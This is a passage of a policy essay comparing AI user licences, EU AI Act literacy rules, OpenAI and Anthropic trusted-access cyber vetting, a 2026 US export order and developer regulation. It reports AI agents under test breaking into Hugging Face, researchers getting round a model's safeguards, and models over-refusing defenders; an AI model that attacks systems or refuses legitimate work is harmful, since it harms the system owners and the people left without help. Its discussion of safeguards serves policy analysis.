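Another of the Act's categories, general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", is closer to what the proponents fear. The Act ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A licence for those models would cover the people who could do the most damage, but also a large share of the billion people who use chatbots, most of whom want help with an email or a recipe. Basing the licence on capabilities would therefore include many people who pose little risk, but a licence based on uses is hard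 to check.

### One licence or several

Driving licences come in classes, but the AI plan has only one. Its proponents argued that kinds of model are replaced so quickly that an AI equivalent of the lorry licence would soon be obsolete. This is a fair objection to classes based on a model's technology, but regulators could base them on the possible consequences instead, as the EU does when it sets stricter requirements for drone pilots who fly near bystanders. Those classes would last longer, because a wrong decision about a loan does the same damage whatever kind of model produced it.

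A single exam would also have to suit work in schools, banks and police forces, all of which appear on the high-risk list. It could test general habits, such as checking a model's claims against another source, but not the skills specific to each job.

The think tank interface has proposed a more graded scheme for workplaces. It would sort workers into three tiers by how much they deal with AI and how serious the consequences are, regardless of job title or seniority, and would measure what people in each tier understand. The lowest tier would cover all staff, contractors and service providers, who would need to know what counts as AI, which systems their organisation uses and the general risks. A government could build licence classes on the same principle, but unlike an employer, it would have to find out what people do with AI.

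### What the exam would ask

The proponents of the AI driver's licence put off defining the syllabus. The columnist Cornelia Walther (2025) outlined one in a Psychology Today essay, excerpted in Briefly's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* Her "digital driver's license" would require "double literacy".

Walther describes two halves of literacy, algorithmic and human. Algorithmic literacy is an understanding of how AI works, including the biases in its training data, the limits of pattern recognition, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Human literacy is an understanding of oneself and society. It covers critical thinking, ethical reasoning, the ability to recognise bias and power, and an awareness of one's own mental limits. Walther argues that people without human literacy may be technically skilled but can't judge whether they should do what AI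 lets them do.

An examiner could test most of the algorithmic half with planted mistakes. The human half matters more to the case for a licence, because it deals directly with users who can't see their own ignorance. But it is much harder to examine, because a candidate can define overconfidence correctly and still be overconfident. A compulsory exam in ethical reasoning would also require officials to decide which moral answers pass. Driving examiners have no comparable power, since they judge whether a candidate stops at a red light and not what he thinks about traffic policy.

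Walther supports her proposal with a historical example but gets an important part of it wrong. She writes that the United States introduced vehicle safety standards in 1966, after 49,000 Americans had died in car accidents that year, and that the solution was to require driving licences. But every state already had licences and examinations by 1959, and the 1966 law regulated vehicles. The deaths she cites don't prove that driving tests were useless, since more people might have died without them. Still, the 1966 law added rules for carmakers to an existing licensing system, so her example supports product regulation at least as well as licensing.

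### What European law asks of employers

The EU already imposes a milder duty on organisations. Article 4 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, applies to AI providers and to "deployers", the organisations and people who use AI systems in their work. Both must address the "AI literacy" of their staff and of anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Personal use is exempt, so the Article does not require the son with his mother's medicine to learn anything.

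Article 4 became weaker in July 2026. It originally told organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they only have to support the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the change. Its preamble gives two reasons: companies and other interested parties had reported that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation, and data indicated that it burdened smaller firms in particular. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the new version as a pragmatic adjustment and stressed that the duty remains mandatory.

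Even the stricter version of Article 4 involved no exam. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advised that the article didn't oblige employers to measure what their staff knew. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, the Commission similarly advised that employers needn't issue certificates and could rely on internal records of training. Nobody can be refused access to AI under Article 4, because it sets no standard for an individual to fail. An employer that provides a reasonable course has complied even if its staff learn little from it.

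Article 26 is closer to a licence. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An employer could break the law by giving this role to someone without the skill, so the rule can keep unqualified employees out of it. But the employer decides who is competent, as American employers do with forklift drivers, and no outside examiner checks. The rule also covers only the people who oversee a high-risk system, so an employee who is unqualified for that role can still use a chatbot for other work.

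Employers don't have to comply with Article 26 yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The rules for the listed uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the only competence rule in the Act that binds employers is the weakened duty in Article 4.

### A certificate for pupils

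On 5 November 2026 the European Commission announced a certificate in AI literacy for schoolchildren. It plans to pilot the certificate with 15-year-olds in the 2027/2028 school year, according to Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026). Roxana Minzatu, a vice-president of the Commission, said the certificate would help pupils understand AI, check its answers, notice manipulation and "know when to switch off". These skills overlap a good deal with Walther's double literacy.

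The Austrian magazine News called the certificate a *KI-Führerschein*, or AI driving licence, but in Friedman's terms it is certification, not licensing. News.at's *EU-Kommission plant freiwilligen KI-Führerschein für Schüler* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and that teachers will choose whether to use it in their lessons. The Commission can't make it compulsory, because education belongs to the member states and the Commission has no power to propose laws on it. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reports that the certificate will go to "successful" pupils, so some may fail to get one, but they will still be able to use AI as before.

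The certificate may still help advocates of a licence, because somebody will have to write a syllabus and decide what counts as a pass. The European Commission and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have already produced a framework for teaching AI literacy in schools. The Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* links it to a new assessment of media and AI literacy, planned for 2029 in PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. PISA tests samples of pupils to compare countries, so it can't certify anyone. But it could show whether an exam can measure this kind of knowledge reliably in many languages, as a worldwide licence would require.

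### Training as a condition of access

An organisation that controls access to something valuable can demand training without any new law. The AI driver's licence borrows its online course and exam from medical research. PhysioNet, a data archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares its patient data only with researchers who have passed a research ethics course from CITI, a training provider. PhysioNet enforces this rule itself, without government involvement. Researchers take the course and exam online and have to renew the certificate after five years.

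Employers are in a similar position with the AI services they pay for. They issue the accounts, so they can withhold one until an employee has finished a course, and suspend it if the employee breaks the rules. They also know the work, so they can teach employees about the mistakes that matter in it. Article 4 neither requires employers to withhold accounts in this way nor prevents them from doing so. Making accounts conditional on training is the easiest kind of AI licence to introduce, and it is the only one of the milder schemes that can keep an untrained person from using a tool at all.

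Its reach is limited, though. Researchers who fail PhysioNet's requirement can't easily find the same patient records elsewhere, but an employee without a company account can open a personal one on a phone in a few minutes. An employer can forbid staff to use personal accounts for work, but it can discipline only those it catches. It has no authority over how they use AI at home, where supporters of a universal test think nobody is teaching people at all.

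## The case for vetting only the users of dangerous capabilities

An AI company can control access more tightly than an employer can, because it can withhold a function from every account until it has checked the user's identity. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with the abilities that would most help someone break into computers, a practice usually called trusted access. Its supporters would let a billion people go on writing emails and planning holidays without a test, and vet only the much smaller number who want dual-use capabilities.

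### The same request from two people

Suppose somebody gives a model the code of a widely used hospital booking system and asks it to find the security flaws. The same request could come from a hospital's security officer who wants to fix the flaws or from an attacker who wants to exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". If the provider knows nothing about the user, its model has to either help both people or refuse both and leave the hospital's flaws open.

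*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that AI models refuse legitimate requests and answer some harmful ones because providers can't tell from the conversation who is asking or why. It proposes that providers verify users and give dual-use answers only to those who are verified. The proposal is high-level and leaves the choice of checks largely to the companies.

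Suppose 1,000 people ask for this kind of help, and ten of them are attackers. A model that refuses everyone turns away 990 defenders, and a model that helps everyone helps all ten attackers. If the provider vets its users, and nine in ten defenders but only one in ten attackers get through, the model helps 891 defenders and one attacker. The benefit comes entirely from the gap between those two pass rates, so vetting would add only paperwork if attackers won approval as easily as defenders. Even when vetting works this well, 99 defenders are worse off than they would be with open access, because they failed the check or never applied.

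Refusing dangerous capabilities to everyone has already hurt the victim of a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). The refusals did not stop the attacking agents, which were using other models.

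Most of these refusals come from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets them for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June. The classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as those for a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). They also block ambiguous requests, such as those to find vulnerabilities, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Widening this margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

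There are options between refusing both people and helping both. A model can help partway, by repairing a flaw without writing the code that exploits it, and a provider can look at more than one request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes reviews of a whole account, which help the company distinguish persistent malicious behaviour from legitimate security work that uses the same technical ideas. But such patterns take time to appear, and an attacker may have what he needs by then, so it helps to know who the user is from the first request.

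### From promotion to denial

Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, turned this idea into a range of policies. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and they call their strategy "differential access": a developer should shape access to its models so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They describe three approaches, from the loosest to the strictest:

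- Promote access. For capabilities with little risk, the developer encourages defenders to take them up.
- Manage access. For riskier capabilities, the developer sets conditions on who may use them and how.
- Deny by default. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer shuts out nearly everyone and makes exceptions for selected defenders.

The developer would choose among these approaches according to what the model can do and the role and experience of the defenders who would use it. Even under the strictest approach, Ee and colleagues want defenders to have priority, so they can prepare before their adversaries get similar capabilities.

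Differential access aims only to give defenders a head start, because Ee and colleagues expect attackers to get comparable tools eventually, perhaps from an open-weight model. The head start helps most if software contains a limited number of serious flaws that defenders can find and repair first. Nobody knows whether it does. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, called this "a big open question" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. If better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders would need early access to each new model, and vetting would have to continue indefinitely.

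Anthropic began near the strict end of the range. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), it offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations in April 2026, after warning that the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. OpenAI saw similar risks but tried to reach more defenders by vetting more of them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

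OpenAI started its scheme on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It set aside $10 million in credits for teams that defend open-source software and critical infrastructure, the kind of measure that *Asymmetry by Design* calls promotion. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

The company then added levels of access, along with a series of specialised models that refuse fewer requests. In April, users who passed the highest level of verification could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI announced that model's successor on 7 May, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It reserved the successor for work such as penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. It left everyday tasks, such as reviewing and repairing code, to the ordinary GPT-5.5, which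 anyone could use.

The scheme is now part of a programme called Daybreak and has two levels above standard access, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on mid-range models such as GPT-6 Sol. On the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, users with Blue access alone still get the standard safeguards, and only Red reduces refusals, according to OpenAI's overview. Organisations with Red access can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

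OpenAI was most cautious with the first Astra model, in September. It was the first model OpenAI had planned to release that met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In one evaluation it refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and said it would widen access once it was confident in the model's calibration.

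An individual who wants Daybreak access needs a paid subscription and has to prove his identity. This includes a government ID check and a "know your customer" check of the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI rejects anyone whose documents show that he is under 18, and does not offer the scheme in every region.

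Since 1 October individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The secret stored on the key cannot be copied to another device, so a thief who steals an approved user's password still can't get in, though the user could lend the key to someone else. Anyone who removes the key from the account or turns off the extra security can lose approval and have to verify their identity and apply again.

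OpenAI said in mid-2026 that it weighed identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Driving examiners don't consider anything like the last of these, such as whether the public will benefit from a learner's trips, but OpenAI has reason to prefer a team that protects a million bank customers to an equally honest hobbyist. This discretion also lets AI companies decide which security firms get the best tools, which is why Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls them kingmakers.

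OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. When the company found a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew Blue access from the people affected, apologised and asked them to apply again. An American pilot who loses a certificate can appeal to a separate government body, the National Transportation Safety Board, but a security researcher whom OpenAI turns down has no such body, although he keeps his ordinary ChatGPT account.

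### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Within about six months, Anthropic went from sharing its Mythos models with a short list of partners to taking open applications. The partners had joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview and then Mythos 5 for defensive work. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to vet many more users. Since 6 October, individual researchers with a paid subscription have been able to apply to use the latest Mythos models with looser safeguards.

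Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, none of which users need in order to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts with the ordinary models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
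| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof that the organisation does offensive security work | The same checks, plus authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

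A red team plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences. It needs more freedom than other defenders because it has to prove that a flaw lets someone in. Even so, all three tiers prohibit extortion, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and any request for which the user states a malicious purpose.

Individuals prove their identity with a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. They then describe their security work. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and one of their administrators applies for everyone. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

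Organisations must also declare that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, users must log in with a second proof of identity besides a password, and the organisation must replace its access keys (the codes that let its software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will also require a login method that resists fake websites and will no longer accept long-lived keys. The Red Team tier adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds centrally managed logins and protection against malware.

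The AI driver's licence does not include background checks like these, which its proponents rejected as slow, costly and unpopular. They are easier to justify for a team of 75 than for a whole population. But the employer carries them out, so Anthropic relies on the employer's word.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The main exception covers only internal work by organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Data retention is a real drawback for a security team, whose conversations with a model may describe the weak points of its own network. But without the records, Anthropic would be much less likely to notice an approved user attacking someone.

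Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent research of the kind done for bug bounties. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients must get separate approval for each service, and may show clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. This makes it harder for an approved firm to pass on its access, though resold accounts remain a problem for any such scheme.

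Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit of its Red Team or Specialized tier, the loosened safeguards automatically tighten again in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

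### How much skill the schemes require

Neither company requires an exam. A person can get individual access with an identity document, a description of their work and, at OpenAI, a paid account and a security key. None of these shows that they can tell a real flaw from a false one in the model's output.

Anthropic first asks for evidence of skill at its Red Team tier, where the requirements depend on the applicant. A company's own red team must prove that the company has a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide one of three things: professional certificates held by team members, public evidence of its work such as conference talks, or a redacted test report. One accepted certificate is the OSCP, whose exam gives candidates about a day to break into a set of practice machines. An established testing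 firm can qualify without a certificate, for instance through membership of a recognised industry body.

Only small firms without that kind of recognition have to employ people who have passed an exam. At least two of their testers must hold certificates in offensive security, but the rest need none. The firms also need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services and proof of recent work.

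So the Red Team tier has a competence threshold in places, but it applies to the team, not to each operator. The certificates seem to serve mainly as evidence that the firm does the work it describes. A fake company would find it harder to produce two certified testers and a client's reference than to write a convincing description of itself. Whether the rest of the vetting can detect bad intent is a separate problem.

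The Defense tier is further from an operator licence. On Anthropic's Team plan, a subscription for small groups, once one administrator passes the checks, the safeguards are loosened for every user in the organisation, including any who do no security work. The FAA's draft rule for long-distance drone flights likewise makes the company answerable for its staff, but it requires the company to train them.

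Competence would be worth testing, at least for the higher tiers. A penetration tester with good intentions can crash a hospital's live system. An AI agent that works for hours may also stray onto computers whose owners haven't agreed to the test, and the person in charge has to notice and stop it. The established certificates examine whether people can break into machines themselves, and weren't designed to examine whether they can supervise a model that does it faster than they can follow. Because the group is small and the task fairly well defined, an examiner could test this on a simulated network, much as the NRC does with reactor operators.

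### Biology

In biology too, legitimate and malicious users may ask the same questions. A vaccine developer and someone who wants to cause an epidemic may both need to know what makes a virus spread. Since 2025 OpenAI has let some vetted customers in the life sciences use models with fewer restrictions on biology. No customer gets access by default, and OpenAI considers the purpose of the research and the applicant's safety and security controls.

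There are good reasons to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, so a head start for defenders is worth less. Vetting can also rely more on existing institutions, because serious biological work usually takes place in laboratories with their own safety officers and rules. Virologists rarely work outside an institution, whereas independent security researchers are common and often useful.

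Approval in one field does not carry over to the other. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the normal biology safeguards in place for members at every tier, so a penetration tester gets no more help with biological viruses than an ordinary user. Vetting by capability allows this separation, unlike a single licence for all advanced AI.

### The US government chooses the users

In June 2026 the US government took a direct part in deciding who could use two companies' models. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

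Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a suspension of all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models.

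The government did not publish detailed reasons for the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that it relied on two powers. One allows controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require an export licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and worries about Chinese access and a call from Amazon's chief executive reportedly alarmed officials.

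If officials believed that a foreign intelligence service could use the public version to access Mythos's full abilities, they had a reason to act within days and say little. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence some factual basis. It also found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. The Commerce Department had long not treated remote use of software as an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

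The technical case was weaker. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the test, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Attackers could therefore still get most of what Amazon's report described from other models after Fable 5 was taken away, while defenders lost everything else it could do.

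Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the order. He mainly objected that the government had applied a standard "that's never been written down". When the FAA grounds a Boeing aircraft, he told Hendrix, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again, but Anthropic knew neither. He also feared that customers abroad would stop relying on American AI. Axios reported warnings from security experts that AI companies afraid of the same treatment might remove functions that defenders already use. Stamos suggested that officials had either overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or wanted to punish a company they disliked. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner also asked whether the motive was really national security.

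The comparison with aircraft is limited because the FAA's standards rest on decades of crashes and investigations. AI regulators have no such record, so they may sometimes need to act before a rule exists. But an emergency power can still come with a stated reason, a deadline and a route to appeal. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

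Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The order barred a Canadian defending a hospital in Toronto but not an American criminal. It also applied to each model as a whole, so a French translator lost access to Fable 5 along with any foreign hackers. The argument for trusted access is that a provider can restrict only the dangerous function. A company that already had its users' passport records could at least have kept serving its American customers, but the same records would make it easier for a government to shut out foreigners again.

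On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The test had changed from a person's nationality to their employer, which is close to the test the companies use in their own schemes.

On the same day, at the government's request but without an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited Bloomberg. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI was already choosing who could use its most permissive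 models, so it can't have objected to all vetting. But its own scheme left the general model open to everyone, while the preview withheld GPT-5.6 even from people who wanted it for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often, so the ban on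 foreigners ended partly in exchange for a model that refused more requests from everyone.

Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol opened to the public on 9 July, after the government approved a broad release. Officials still help choose who gets the highest level of access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which is the main reason it sets no target decision time.

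## The case for regulating the maker instead of the user

Many people who worry about AI would rather regulate the companies that make it than test or vet the people who use it. They argue that a few makers can fix a hazard once, while hundreds of millions of users would each have to avoid it every time. Suppose 100 million people a year get the same wrong answer about mixing two medicines. If a course taught 99% of them to spot the mistake, a million would still believe it. If the maker corrected the model, nobody would see the mistake.

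Aircraft designers did something similar when they gave pilots levers they could tell apart by touch, but the main precedent is the American car safety law of 1966.

### From the driver to the car

Until the 1960s, American safety campaigns focused on roads and drivers. Carmakers supported these campaigns while building bigger, faster and more powerful cars. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that Ford advertised a car on its safety features in 1956, and that the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches when the model didn't sell.

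Safety advocates often blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this view in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He described a crash as two collisions, in which the car hits something and then the people inside hit the car. Better driving can prevent the first collision, but a designer can make the second survivable whatever caused the crash. Nader told a Senate committee in February 1966 that people needed "a second line of defense" even when the driver was careless or drunk. He cited federal researchers who had found that most accidents involved ordinary, normally responsible drivers near the limits of their ability. If they were right, a harder driving test would have kept few of those drivers off the road.

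General Motors hired private investigators to look for material to discredit Nader. The company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing, and Nader's book became a bestseller. The vehicle safety bill passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 317 to 0.

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the government to set practicable, objective minimum standards for vehicle performance. It banned the sale of new cars that didn't meet them and required manufacturers to give notice of defects. Carmakers could still face lawsuits even if they complied. The Act also set out to expand a national register of drivers, and President Johnson signed a second law the same day to support state road safety programmes.

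### How many lives safer cars saved

The best-known estimate of what followed comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) calculated that seat belts, air bags and other vehicle technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

Kahane's method starts from NHTSA's studies of individual features, most of which compared cars built just before and just after a model received the feature. If 1,000 unbelted drivers of 1960 cars would die in frontal crashes with other vehicles, energy-absorbing steering columns would cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags would cut that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane worked backwards from actual deaths. For every 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in cars with all three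 features, he inferred that 1,000 would have died without them, so the features had saved 619.

Nobody can identify those 619 people. In a shorter paper, also called *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane called this step "a leap of faith". The model also assumes that people would have driven as far, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, and Kahane's figures would not show any resulting increase in crashes. Kahane suggested that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded stricter licensing, which could have saved some of the same people.

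The estimate measures more than the effect of the law, because it includes features that carmakers fitted before a standard required them and some that no standard ever required. Still, vehicle technology prevented only about 1% of potential deaths among car occupants in 1967, the year before the first standards applied, and 56% in 2012.

Seat belts, which work only if people fasten them, account for more than half of the lives saved. The yearly number of lives saved more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, when states began to require belt use, which got people to wear the belts that makers had put in their cars years earlier. Features that need nothing from the occupant, such as air bags and stronger door locks, account for about 45% of the total.

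Car occupant deaths per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane credited changes in vehicles with a 56% reduction in risk, and everything else, including better roads and medicine, measures against drink-driving, and a smaller share of young drivers, with a 57% reduction. Together, the two reductions leave about 19% of the original rate. He didn't estimate the effect of driving tests separately, so his figures can't show whether seat belts did more good than licensing.

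All but about 2,900 of the people saved by these technologies were inside a vehicle. Some of them were victims of another driver's mistake, but the technologies saved very few pedestrians or cyclists, whose safety is a large part of the case for licensing drivers. An AI company could likewise make its product much safer for its customers while doing little for the people those customers harm.

### Licences for AI developers

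Setting standards like those for cars requires knowing what to measure. Some proposals for AI go further by requiring developers to get permission first. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes what such a licence might involve. Its co-authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper focuses on "frontier" models, which are general models capable enough that they might seriously endanger public safety. Dangerous abilities can appear in these models without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly.

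A government could require a licence at either of two stages:

- A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that it met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it.
- A development licence would apply earlier. The developer might have to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before starting to train it.

Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally first. They pointed out that American law already regulates experimental aircraft and laboratories that hold dangerous germs. But they wanted licences only for activities that could cause large-scale harm, and thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be too burdensome. They also warned that developers might come to dominate a less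 knowledgeable regulator.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, answered Altman in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He had overseen more than three million radio licences and thought the licences had come to protect their holders more than the public. He also expected open models to make unlicensed "pirate AI" as easy to run as an unlicensed radio station he had shut down as chairman, which consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

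Wheeler kept two parts of Altman's plan, the standards and the dedicated regulator, and wanted them to cover every provider of AI. The standards would govern a product's effects and leave its design to the maker. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the commission's limits on radio emissions. An engineer can measure a toy's emissions in a laboratory, but it is much harder to predict how often a general-purpose model will help someone commit fraud, because that depends on who uses it and what they ask.

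In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating the company as a whole. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into advanced general AI. They left open what such companies would have to do, and a licence is only one possibility.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had two main reasons for preferring to regulate companies rather than models. The first was that lawmakers can't easily tell which models are dangerous. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Shortly before the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The second was that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer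 may fail to guard its research secrets, or run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than alone. They compared AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

The risk of deceptive models is also a strong reason not to rely on users. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect that tendency, and may be deceived themselves. Preparing for a competence test could teach users that such models exist, but it could hardly teach them to find a flaw that the developer's own researchers had missed.

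### What legislators adopted

Western lawmakers have mostly required AI developers to test and disclose rather than to get a licence. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need approval before release, so in Friedman's terms this is closer to registration. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law combines a threshold for the computation used in training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised, with a test of company size, which they favoured.

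China comes closer to requiring a licence for deployment. Since 2023, companies there have had to file chatbots with the authorities and complete a security assessment before offering them to the public. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, which shows that a government can use a licence for more than preventing accidents.

The American order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 also worked like a licence for a few weeks. Anthropic could not restore full access until officials agreed, though the company had no published standard to meet.

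### When the car drives itself

Seat belts and air bags protect people from a driver's mistakes. A self-driving car has no human driver, so lawmakers must decide who takes over the driver's duties. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives most of them to companies.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants its cars to drive themselves on British roads must apply for authorisation. If it succeeds, it becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the cars drive. Britain has tested people's driving competence since 1935, and the Act applies a similar idea to machines by requiring the government to write safety principles that use "careful and competent human drivers" as the benchmark.

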